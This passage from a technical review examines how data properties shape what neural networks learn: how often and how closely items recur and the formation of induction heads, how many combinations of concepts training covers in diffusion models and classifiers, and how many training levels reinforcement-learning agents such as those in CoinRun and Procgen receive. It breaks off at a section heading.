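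Measuring the circuit also matters, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence, no induction head could form, yet sufficiently wide networks still showed all four phases. With enough chains and a large enough task vector, the circuit that normally memorizes can learn to generalize. An experimenter would class these networks as memorizing if they looked only for an induction head, and would assume the networks had one if they looked only at performance on new chains. Measuring the attention pattern and inserting a task vector from another sequence would help show which circuit a network uses.

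## Varying how often and how closely items recur

Two training sets can contain the same items in the same numbers and still teach a network different things, because the items can be grouped into sequences differently. Suppose a training set has four characters, A to D, and each appears four times with its label. The set could consist of the sequence ABCD four times, or of AABB twice and CCDD twice. If a network has to label the last character of each sequence, it can look back at an earlier labelled copy of that character in the second arrangement but not in the first.

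An experimenter can vary the arrangement alone by changing which items appear together while keeping the number of sequences, their length and the overall frequency of each item the same. Two quantities with different effects then describe how bursty the data are: p, the share of sequences guaranteed to contain an earlier match for the final item, and r, the number of matches in such a sequence.

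### Bursts of handwritten characters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer on handwritten characters, in an experiment that Singh and colleagues later extended to study transience. The images came from Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters, and the network again had to label the ninth image after eight labelled ones. In the bursty training sequences, three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth. Three more showed a second character, so the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the group chose the images at random. They used three or five seeds per setting.

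The group tested each network for both in-context learning and *in-weights learning*, which means recalling labels stored in the weights. The in-context test was the one that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters absent from training. The in-weights test used training characters that each appeared only once in the sequence, and guessing on it was right about 1 time in 1,600.

| Property | Settings | Effect of increasing it | Shape of the change |
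|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bursty sequences (p) | Several values | More in-context learning, less in-weights learning | Graded |
| Number of characters | 100 to 12,800 | More in-context learning, less in-weights learning | Graded |
| Labels per character | One or several, fixed within a sequence | More in-context learning | Graded |
| Variation within a character | One identical image, one image with added noise, or 20 different drawings | More in-context learning in most cases, less in-weights learning | Graded, with a limit |

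Adding characters also makes each one rarer. Chan and colleagues tested whether this explained the decline in memorizing, and found that networks with 1,600 characters still memorized much more slowly after the same number of exposures to each character. The result for 12,800 characters is harder to interpret because the group reached that number by rotating and flipping the original images. Some characters look the same after a rotation, so they had several labels, which also encourages in-context learning.

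The effect of variation within a character surprised the group, since varied drawings make labelling harder. The added difficulty slowed memorizing more than copying. With all 20 drawings, though, the task was hard enough to limit both kinds of learning.

Each sweep tested only a few settings, and the curves are averages over seeds. A sudden change between neighbouring settings, or a split between successful and unsuccessful seeds, could therefore look like a gradual rise. The results show which way each property pushes a network, but they do not locate a threshold.

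Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary, never scored above chance on the in-context test. Chan and colleagues tried a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, at depths of 2 and 12 layers, with 15 combinations of learning rate and warm-up for each. The transformers recalled labels at least as well as the recurrent networks did, so a stronger preference for memorizing can't explain the recurrent networks' failure. Limited memory for earlier examples is a more likely cause, because memory predicted in-context learning better than parameter count did in Kirsch's comparison of architectures. The experiment did not include the newer linear recurrent networks.

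### Skewed frequencies

In most of these experiments, every character was equally common overall. Words in a language are not. Their frequencies roughly follow a *Zipfian* distribution, in which the item of rank x appears with a probability proportional to

1/x^α

At α = 0 all items are equally common, and a larger α makes the distribution more skewed. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up 0.08 per cent of the data at α = 0, about 29 per cent at α = 1 and about 94 per cent at α = 2.

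Chan and colleagues varied α with p fixed at 0.9. With no skew, the networks learned in context and memorized nothing. As skew increased, in-context learning declined and recall of the ten most common characters improved. Both abilities were high at α = 1, which is close to the value for many natural languages. At α = 3, recall of the common characters fell again, because three characters made up 97 per cent of the data. The networks never memorized the rare characters at any level of skew.

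Each ability changes gradually, but networks have both only within a narrow range. The width of that range also depends on the scoring. The in-context test compared only the scores for the two labels in the prompt. When the group let the networks choose among all labels, those trained at α = 1 did noticeably worse, though still better than chance, because they often gave a label that was not in the prompt despite being able to copy one that was.

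Changing α changes the effective number of tasks as well as the arrangement. At high skew, a few characters supply nearly all the training sequences, so the effective number of tasks is small even though the list of characters is long. The loss of in-context learning at high skew therefore resembles what happens below a task-diversity threshold.

### The learning signal for an induction head

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these results in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and a three-layer classifier. Reddy replaced the images with random vectors plus noise. Each prompt held K = 8 labelled items and a target to label, with C = 32 possible labels. Raising the number of characters, the variation within a character, or r again favoured in-context learning, and α = 1 again allowed both kinds of learning.

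The network learned in context by forming an induction head, as in the Markov-chain task. Here the first layer copies each item's content to the label after it. The second layer then finds the label that holds the target's content and passes that label to the classifier.

This circuit lowers the training loss only on sequences where the target has an earlier match, so the network learns it only from items that recur within a sequence. When an item recurs in a different sequence, the network only gets better at recalling its memorized label.

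The induction head appeared abruptly during training. Reddy explained this with a simplified loss that has three quantities, all starting at zero. One, a₁, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. Another, a₂, sets how strongly the target attends to the matching label, and s measures how well the classifier tells the labels apart:

y = a₂ e^(a₁) / (e^(a₁) + K)

z = s (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2K)

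z′ = s e^y / (e^y + 2K)

loss = log[1 + (K − 1)e^(−z) + (C − K)e^(−z′)]

The term with z covers the wrong labels in the prompt, and the term with z′ covers labels that aren't in the prompt. While a₂ is zero, y and z are both zero, whatever the value of s, so the network can only learn to rule out labels missing from the prompt. This raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Changing a₂ has no effect on the loss until s has grown, and changing a₁ has none until a₂ has grown, so learning is slow at first. Once all three are above zero, each one increases the signal to the others, and the loss drops suddenly.

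If so, the head should form less reliably without the easy first step. Reddy removed that step by using only eight labels, so every prompt contained all of them and the network could not rule any out. In two of six seeds the network still learned to copy, and in the other four it settled on a worse solution. Whether an induction head forms can therefore depend on the ratio of labels to items, which has nothing to do with recurrence.

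### How much repetition speeds it up

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of repetition on learning time. *Sparse attention* means attending to a few positions out of many, as both layers of an induction head do. In the paper's simplest task, the network receives a sequence of L random vectors and must output a fixed linear function of the only relevant one. At first the network attends equally to every position, so the relevant vector has a weight of only 1/L. Focusing attention on that vector doesn't help until the network has started to learn the linear function. After that, improvement in each helps the other improve. The loss stays on a plateau for a long time and then falls quickly.

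If the relevant vector appears r times in the sequence, the time the loss takes to fall by a small fraction ε is approximately

t = (√d L / 2r) ln(2ε √d L / r)

where d is the dimension of the vectors. Only the ratio L/r matters, so doubling the repeats has the same effect as halving the length of the sequence. In simulations of the simplified model, the plateau shortened almost exactly in proportion to r. In two-layer transformers trained with the Adam optimizer, it scaled as (L/r)^0.80, so doubling the repeats shortened it by about 43 per cent. The relationship was smooth, with no value of r at which it broke. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads.

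Zucchet and colleagues also tested repetition across sequences by making one special vector the relevant one with probability q. The plateau in the simplified model is then proportional to

√d L / √(q²d + (1 − q)²)

With d = 64, setting q to 0.1 shortens the plateau by about 17 per cent, and setting it to 0.5 cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length. The network quickly learns the right output for the common vector. Attending to the relevant position then becomes useful, which helps the network learn the other vectors. The advantage is temporary, because the network learns the remaining directions more slowly in the long run. The early speedup may partly explain why a skewed distribution can help a network learn to copy.

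The group then studied the key-value recall task, which transformers typically solve with an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long. Repetition within training sequences sped up learning by as much as four times, and repetition across them by as much as two, measured on test sequences without repeats.

With too much repetition, networks learned a different solution. If the queried key usually appears twice or more in the training sequences, a network can do well by giving the most frequent value, without matching keys. Networks trained this way did well on the training data and badly on sequences without repeats. With large amounts of repetition, test accuracy began to rise late in training, probably because a small share of the training sequences still had no repeats. Chan's second repeated character blocks this shortcut. *Contrast Matters*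 (2026) treats burstiness as a matter of degree, measured by how similar the examples in a prompt are to the target. It also finds that the examples in a prompt must contrast with one another for the network to learn more than indiscriminate label copying.

### Competition from memorized associations

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analysed the signal that reaches an induction head when the network can also memorize. They proved that, for simplified attention-only transformers and a broad class of copying tasks, if the weights start within a small set of interpretable directions, gradient descent keeps them there. A two-layer network has 28 of these directions, but when they trained one, learning happened mostly in four. Three of these make up the induction head, and the fourth stores memorized pairs. Training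 only those four gave very similar learning curves.

The memorizing direction was nearly complete before the other three had moved much. After that, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to a share of its original size,

f + (1 − f)v

where f is the share of rare tokens, which the network never sees often enough to memorize, and v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. This is the share of the data that memorized pairs get wrong. If f is 5 per cent and v is 10 per cent, the induction head gets about 14.5 per cent of the original signal. Burstiness works in the other direction. When the relevant pair appears r times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient for the induction head is r times as large. If the two effects simply multiply, about seven copies would cancel the reduction in this example.

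The formula has no threshold, except that the signal vanishes when f and v are both zero. Other values affect only how long the induction head takes to form, at least under plain gradient descent. Adam rescales its updates, so a gradient seven times smaller does not necessarily make learning seven times slower.

Musat and colleagues did find abrupt changes when they varied the starting weights instead of the data. A three-layer network can build an induction head from any two of its layers. They varied the starting strength of two components and recorded which head formed. The change was sharp between heads that needed the same layer for different purposes, but gradual between two heads that shared a component and could develop together.

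### A threshold or a change in timing

The number of matches, r, mainly affects how long learning takes, but this can look like a threshold if every run in a sweep stops at the same step. As a made-up example, suppose a transformer takes 50,000 steps to leave the plateau at r = 1. By the 0.80 power law, it would take about 29,000 at r = 2. An experimenter who stopped every run at 30,000 steps would conclude that copying needs at least two matches. On some of Zucchet's hardest tasks, the model had not left the plateau when the runs ended at 50,000 steps.

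A change in timing can also change the outcome if the network is memorizing at the same time. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer had to start copying before memorization removed the error from which it could learn to copy, and the threshold number of tasks grew as the 1.43 power of the time the attention head needed to form. If that relationship held here, burstiness that made the head form four times as fast would lower the task-diversity threshold about sevenfold, without having a threshold of its own.

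The share of bursty sequences, p, can directly determine the final solution. Reddy's network eventually memorized labels whenever p was below 1. Copying fails on sequences without a match, so it can't reach the lowest loss, while memorized labels work on every sequence. The final solution therefore changes abruptly at p = 1. Chan's networks learned in context at p = 0.9, but some of them drifted towards memorizing during their 500,000 steps, so they may have been partway through a switch to memorizing.

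Copying can fade even at p = 1. It persisted in Reddy's small network, but in-context learning faded in Singh's much longer runs with larger transformers. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorize their finite training data.

Changing the labels more clearly separates r's effect on timing from the effect of competition. When Reddy added sequences of new items with random labels, which only copying can solve, the network learned and kept both methods. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar contrast with two versions of an Omniglot task. In the first, the labels are fixed and training lasts 40 million steps. In the second, every sequence randomly reassigns the labels 0 and 1, which makes memorized labels useless, and training lasts 1 million steps. Varying r in the second version would measure only its effect on timing,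 while varying it in the first would also include the effect of competition.

An experimenter could test the final solution more directly with the method used for ungrokking, by taking a network that already has an induction head and continuing to train it on the same items with less burstiness. If copying disappeared below the same value of p at which it failed to last in networks trained from scratch, the threshold would depend on the data and not on how hard the circuit is to find.

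### Recurrence in text and video

Burstiness in ordinary text has at least two parts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates the *frequency* of repeats from their *reliability*. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared with a successor comes up again, and reliability is how often the same successor follows. After "Marie Curie", for example, a second "Marie" adds to the frequency, and a second "Curie" after it adds to the reliability. Chan's bursty sequences raised both at once.

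Induction heads were absent or very weak in models trained with a context of 32 tokens. From this, the paper speculates that the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.2 for frequency and between 0.1 and 0.15 for reliability. Longer contexts contain more repeats, so frequency and reliability both rose with context length, and this comparison does not show which one mattered. The figures are better treated as a starting range for a sweep than as measured thresholds.

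In *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the same properties on models that describe first-person videos. Each training example had 16 clips with descriptions, followed by a clip to describe. In the bursty version, half of the 16 clips showed the same kind of action as the clip to be described, and the other half showed the same kind of object. The comparison version used 16 random clips. To vary skew, they trained on the 100 most common actions, the 500 most common, or all the common actions, repeating clips in the smaller sets to make all three the same size. Burstiness, skew and varied wording each helped the models learn from examples, to different degrees.

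Comparing sets of equal size does not isolate the effect of skew here, because the smaller sets also had fewer distinct actions and repeated each clip more often. The models also included a pretrained language model whose weights stayed fixed. The experiment therefore shows that the arrangement of the data affects how well such a model uses video examples, but it does not show whether burstiness would make in-context learning appear in a network trained from scratch.

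## Varying how many combinations of concepts are covered

Training examples can combine several concepts, such as a color and a shape, and an experimenter can vary which combinations appear. A set of images may include many red objects and many triangles but no red triangles. *Compositional generalization* means handling combinations that were absent from training but whose individual concepts were present. *Coverage* is the share of possible combinations that appears in training.

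### How many combinations determine a rule

Three attributes with ten values each, such as shape, colour and size, make 1,000 combinations. Suppose the price of each combination is the sum of one amount for its shape, one for its colour and one for its size. A learner who knows that the rule is additive can work out all 1,000 prices from 28 of them, those of one base combination and the 27 others that differ from it in a single attribute. If the base costs 10, and changing only its shape, colour or size raises the price to 13, 12 or 15 respectively, then making all three changes raises it to 10 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 20.

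The number of prices the learner needs depends on the structure of the rule. If each pair of values can also carry its own surcharge, so that red triangles cost extra, the learner needs 1 + 27 + 243 = 271 prices. If every combination has an unrelated price, the learner cannot work out the last one from the other 999. The necessary coverage is therefore 2.8 per cent when each value simply adds its own amount, 27.1 per cent with pair surcharges and 100 per cent with unrelated prices.

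It also matters which combinations the training set contains. The three designs below all have 10 per cent coverage.

| 100 combinations chosen by | Single values seen (of 30) | Pairs of values seen (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the colour red throughout | 21 | 120 |
| Drawing at random | Almost certainly 30 | About 196 |
| Using every shape with every size once, and rotating the colours | 30 | 300 |

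The first design gives no information about nine of the ten colours. The random design almost certainly determines an additive rule but leaves about a third of the pairs unseen, while the rotating design includes every pair. A sweep reported only as "10 per cent coverage" could have used any of these designs.

### Unseen combinations in diffusion models

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) trained diffusion models on images of a single object, either a circle or a triangle, large or small, and red or blue. Each image came with a code for its three attributes. The 5,000 training images showed only four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one attribute. This is the same design as the 28 prices, on a smaller scale.

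The group then asked the model for the other four combinations. Three of them differ from the nearest training combination in one attribute, and the small blue triangle differs in two. The model learned to give the three nearer combinations the right colour at around the 20th epoch, and its accuracy on small blue triangles jumped at around the 40th. Coverage stayed at 50 per cent throughout, so this was a transition over training time.

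A different set of four combinations, in which the only small object was a blue triangle, failed. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. It did not learn an additive rule, even though these four combinations would determine one, because a learner could subtract the known effects of shape and colour from the small blue triangle to find the effect of size. Further training on one missing combination didn't repair the model, and when that combination was a small circle, the model lost some of what it had learned about other concepts.

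Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of images of one training combination from 0 to 300. The model learned to change colours after about 10 images of large blue circles. It learned to change shapes only when the number of images of large red triangles passed a critical value. But they also found that models take many more optimizer steps to combine rare concepts, so these thresholds may depend on when training stopped.

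### Why a product of skills can look abrupt

Okawa and colleagues scored each image by using classifiers to estimate the probability that each attribute was right, then multiplying the three probabilities. On this score, the ability to draw small blue triangles appeared suddenly, but progress looked smooth when they combined the attributes additively. They propose that abilities requiring several skills emerge abruptly because the model needs all of them at once.

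Their simplified model treats each skill as a coin flip at every step. If a skill has a chance h of being learned in one step, and the network never forgets it, the probability that the network has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − h)^t)^n

The time at which P reaches a chosen level P* is

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − h)

With h = 0.01, a single skill has an even chance of having appeared after 69 steps. For all the skills to have an even chance of having appeared, it takes 123 steps with two skills, 183 with four and 248 with eight. Each doubling adds about 60 steps, so the time grows only logarithmically with the number of skills.

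The curve for eight skills looks more abrupt than the curve for one because P stays near zero for so long before rising, but the rise itself takes more steps. With one skill, P rises from 10 to 90 per cent between about steps 10 and 229, a span of 219 steps and a 22-fold increase in training time. With eight skills, it does so between about steps 138 and 432, a span of 294 steps but only a threefold increase.

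The same argument applies to data coverage if each skill becomes more reliable as coverage grows. Steady gains on each skill can then produce a steep rise in fully correct outputs, just as steady gains on each digit do for ten-digit answers. It is reasonable to count an output as correct only if every attribute is right, since a small blue triangle has to be small, blue and triangular. But a steep rise in this combined score reflects no change inside the network beyond the changes in the separate skills.

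Multiplication explains only part of Okawa's jump. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the 4th epoch, but it drew almost everything in red, the majority colour, until about the 10th, and it did not master colour for the small triangles until much later. Because the probabilities for shape and size were already high, the product of all three mostly followed the probability for colour. The jump therefore came largely from the model learning colour late, and multiplying the probabilities hid its earlier progress on shape and size.

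### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A network may be able to combine two concepts before it does so when prompted. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out small blue circles. Early in training, the models generated large blue or small red circles when prompted for small blue ones. Which one they generated depended on whether the training images differed more in colour or in size, and the models learned the attribute with the larger difference first.

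Park and colleagues then compared three ways of asking for the held-out combination in five training runs. With an ordinary prompt, some runs reached about 100 per cent accuracy after around 8,000 steps and others never did. The second method added or subtracted the part of the model's internal representation of the prompt that corresponded to a concept such as blue. The third exaggerated the prompt, for example by changing the requested RGB colour from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Neither of these two methods worked before about 6,000 steps, but both worked in every run from then on.

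The gap was larger on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with images of women wearing hats held out of training. Ordinary prompts had not produced this combination after 2 million steps, but changing the model's internal representation produced it from about 500,000 steps onward.

Unclear prompts also widened the gap. The group hid the word "red" in some of the training prompts for red triangles, then asked the models for blue triangles, which were absent from training. As more prompts were masked, the triangles drawn by the fully trained models changed gradually from blue through purple to red. With half the prompts masked, exaggerated prompts gave full accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. An experiment that varied masking but tested only with ordinary prompts would therefore record failures in networks that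 already had the ability.

Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep an ability out of a model need not remove every relevant image, as long as the number left stays below the critical number. A model that fails on ordinary prompts may still have learned the ability, so developers would have to find the critical number with tests that also try other prompts and interventions.

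### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of the number of images from the effect of the number of combinations. They trained image classifiers to name two attributes, such as an object's shape and colour, and tested them on unseen pairs. With three values per attribute and six of the nine pairs in training, accuracy was near 100 per cent on the training pairs, but for handwritten digits it fell by about 78 per cent on unseen pairs.

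Training on four times as many images of the same pairs hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen pairs remained 60 to 80 per cent lower. The test was severe because each value appeared in only one pair. If every red object is a square, a network can identify the shape from the colour, and more red squares won't correct this. The result shows that extra images can't replace missing combinations when two attributes always occur together, but it is weaker evidence about datasets in which the attributes already vary separately.

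Accuracy on unseen pairs rose as the training data covered more combinations. It was no better than guessing with up to about 10 per cent of pairs, 60 to 80 per cent with between 25 and 75 per cent of pairs, and above 90 per cent on most datasets with more than 75 per cent. Uselis and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on the test pairs themselves, so a network selected in the usual way might need more pairs to reach the same accuracy.

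Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that image generators also do better when trained on many combinations with few images of each than on few combinations with many images of each. Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels worked only up to about 4 pixels above that range and 2 below it. Raising the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, at about the same number of optimizer steps, did not change this kind of extrapolation beyond noise.

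With a fixed number of demonstrations, covering fewer combinations can work better than covering all of them. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), the full set had 64 combinations of three attributes. Covering each single value was not enough for success on unseen combinations, but training on 16 combinations chosen to cover the pairs of values gave a success rate of 78.2 per cent on the rest. Training on all 64 gave 78.6 per cent overall. When there were few demonstrations, training on the 16 worked better than training on all 64 because each combination received more demonstrations. This is compatible with Sethi's result if new combinations are most useful while they still add unseen pairs.

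### Coverage in larger families of tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about scale in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built each task by adding a few weight matrices, called modules, to form a small network. A larger network received a description of the task and had to reproduce the small network's outputs, including for combinations of modules that were not in its training data. They held out between 12.5 and 99.9 per cent of the tasks.

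As the number of possible tasks grew, the number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 on unseen tasks (1 is a perfect match) grew more slowly, so the fraction needed fell. With enough training tasks, larger networks generalized better than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorize.

Redhardt and colleagues explain this in terms of network size. Choosing 3 modules from 16 gives 560 sets, and choosing 6 from 32 gives 906,192. A network that memorized each set separately would have to store about 1,600 times as much in the second case. They prove that a network that combines the modules can reach a given accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, which doubles here. The proof shows that such a network exists, but whether training is guaranteed to find it remains open.

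The selected tasks still had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only with one another. A grid of four colours and four shapes shows why the second condition matters. Suppose colours 1 and 2 appear only with shapes 1 and 2, and colours 3 and 4 only with shapes 3 and 4. Coverage is 50 per cent, and each value appears in two combinations. But raising the amounts for the first two colours by 5 and lowering those for the first two shapes by 5 changes no training price, yet raises the price of colour 1 with shape 3 by 5. A chain in which colour 1 appears with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on, has the same coverage and removes the ambiguity.

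A robot experiment also shows that training on the same percentage of combinations can give different results in problems of different size. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun by training on a third of the possible commands. They succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the unseen commands when there were 180 possible commands, but on 29 per cent when there were 48. An additive rule would have 15 unknowns with 180 commands and 9 with 48, so the robots trained on four commands per unknown in the larger set and fewer than two in the smaller. As with the ratio of fact types in two-step reasoning, the amount of data relative to the size of the rule is more informative than the percentage of combinations covered.

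More data has not always been enough for models to generalize to new combinations on language tasks. *-CFQ* (2020), an early study of turning questions into database queries, found that compositional generalization remained difficult at every training size, though more data kept reducing errors.

### Combinations that are only nominally new

A held-out combination may be equivalent to something the network has already learned. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters. The functions included keeping only the vowels, returning the most frequent letter, and sorting the letters. When the most frequent letter is a vowel, several orders of these functions give the same answer. A network that has seen one order can therefore get another right without learning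 to combine functions.

The group measured this overlap as the share of test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence. Networks trained only on final answers appeared to generalize when the overlap was high, but their accuracy fell to near zero when there was none. A random split of sequences can therefore overstate compositional generalization, and in a sweep over coverage, growing overlap can look like a growing ability to generalize.

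They also varied how much the distribution of functions differed between training and testing, by position and by neighbouring pair. Performance fell steadily as the difference grew, even for networks trained on the intermediate steps. Dropping combinations at random to change coverage may also change these distributions.

### Testing an apparent coverage threshold

These sweeps support a gradual dependence on coverage better than a sharp threshold. Uselis and colleagues' three phases lie on a steadily rising curve, and Redhardt's R² of 0.95 is a chosen cutoff on a continuous measure. Neither result rules out a jump between the coverage levels tested, or jumps in individual seeds that averaging hides. Sethi and colleagues found such variation between seeds when they asked for rotation angles outside the training range. Four of ten seeds succeeded throughout, while three failed badly near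 the farthest angle.

An experimenter who finds a jump can plot each attribute's accuracy on the held-out combinations separately. If every curve is smooth and their product matches the accuracy on whole combinations, the jump comes from requiring all the attributes at once. If one attribute jumps, as colour did in Okawa's work, that attribute may have a threshold. The product is a good prediction only if errors on different attributes are independent. Sethi and colleagues found that they mostly were when one requested value lay outside the training range, except that an unfamiliar position could also cause errors in size, rotation and shape.

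Even a smooth score can be low when a network has the concepts but doesn't use them, so detecting a hidden ability requires a different test. Uselis and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal features to see whether each attribute was present. At about 25 per cent coverage, these classifiers identified the attributes perfectly, while the networks' own accuracy on unseen pairs was 60 to 80 per cent. Part of the later improvement therefore came from how the networks organized and used information they already had. However, the classifiers were trained on every pair, including those held out from the networks, so their success doesn't show that the networks could already generalize.

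How the features combine explains more of the change. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network represents each combination as the sum of one vector per attribute value, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, two suitable combinations per value are enough for a classifier to handle all the others. In a 10-by-10 grid, that is 20 per cent coverage. Their networks became strongly additive only above about 75 per cent coverage, so forming the representation took far more data than using it.

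Redhardt and colleagues found little sign that networks that failed to generalize had a hidden ability to do so. A network usually generalized if a simple linear readout could recover the modules from its activations, and usually failed otherwise. This was true even of networks that received the list of modules directly, because the readout couldn't recover the list from the deeper layers of those that failed. A linear readout could still miss information encoded nonlinearly.

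Repeating a coverage sweep with both ordinary prompts and interventions would distinguish the coverage needed for an ability to form from the coverage needed for prompts to bring it out. The interventions also need a control, since adding a strong "blue" signal might produce blue objects even in a network that can't combine concepts. Park's early checkpoints can serve as that control because the same interventions failed on them.

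## Varying the number of training environments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and training adjusts its weights so that it collects more reward. Its training data are the situations its actions lead to, rather than a fixed set of examples.

Researchers can still control how varied those situations are. Many test games build each *level*, with its own layout of walls, platforms and enemies, from a number called a seed (separate from the random seed of a training run). The same seed always gives the same level, so an experimenter can train an agent on levels from 500 seeds and test it on levels from other seeds. The generalization gap is the difference between the agent's scores on the two sets. An agent that memorizes has in effect stored a route through each training level, while one that generalizes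 can play any level of the game.

### Levels in CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun, in which a character has to get from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps (one step is one action). They used five seeds per setting and two networks, a simple one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

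| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The gap shrank to about 2 points at 4,000 levels for the deeper network and at 16,000 for the simple one. With 100 training levels, the two networks did equally well on new levels, so the deeper network's advantage appeared only once there was enough variety in training. The networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

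Both curves rise gradually. Going from a tenth to nine tenths of the rise in the table took about 25 times as many levels for the deeper network and about 60 times as many for the simple network, interpolating between the measured points. The switch in Nanda's addition runs took at most 1.5 times as much data. The number of levels needed also varies between games. In a maze game, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and closed at around 64,000 to 128,000.

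*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps per run. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers recommended 500 levels as a standard training set because generalization begins to take effect around there. This number marks only the start of a rising curve, and averaging over four seeds could hide a split between runs.

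They also tested network size on 500 levels of each game. Doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in each layer, which multiplies the parameters by about 4 or 16, improved scores on new levels and made learning faster. The simple network from the CoinRun experiment almost completely failed to train.

### Training scores that fall and then rise

In most supervised learning, a network's score on its training set falls as the set grows, because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues found a different pattern in agents trained for 2 billion steps on CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins scattered over each level.

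| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

They attribute the later rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels vary in difficulty, and an agent that learns a general skill on easy levels can use it on harder ones in the same training set. The earlier fall probably occurs because the agent memorizes levels, which works well for 100 levels and badly for 1,600. Many of the Procgen games showed the same rise in training scores "past a certain threshold", but in CoinRun-Platforms this threshold is only the lowest point of a shallow curve.

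The table also shows that adding levels can improve the agent even after the gap has nearly closed. At 6,400 levels the gap was only 0.3 points, but the score on new levels rose by another 4.5 points with unlimited levels. A small gap means only that the agent plays familiar and new levels about equally well. In some Procgen games the gap was small because the agent played both badly.

### Experience per level and exploration

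Cobbe's sweeps fixed the total number of time steps, so agents trained on more levels also had fewer chances to memorize each one. In CoinRun, an agent with 100 training levels had 2.56 million steps on each, while an agent with 16,000 levels had 16,000 steps on each. The agent with unlimited levels saw about 2 million levels for about 128 steps each, or roughly one attempt. To get the same experience per level, the agent with 16,000 levels would have needed to train for 160 times as long as the agent with 100.

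The fixed number of training steps also affects where a curve levels off. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on unlimited levels scored 16 after 2 billion steps, but took about 6 billion to converge, at a score of about 20. A sweep run for 6 billion steps could give different results at every level count.

The training procedure also affects how well agents do on new levels. For agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, penalizing large weights and randomly masking parts of the image both narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new levels or raised scores on new levels. Making the agent act more randomly helped most, but those agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as many as the agents with the weight penalty.

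Unlike a model trained on a fixed dataset, a reinforcement learning agent learns only from the parts of the game it reaches. Cobbe and colleagues demonstrated this by training Procgen agents on a fixed, endless sequence of levels. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent moved to the next one whenever it completed a level. Agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game. They became competent at the first several levels but learned almost nothing that worked on levels in a random order. The number of levels available to an agent can therefore be far larger than the number it trains on, and researchers who vary the number of levels should report both.

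### Levels that separate two goals

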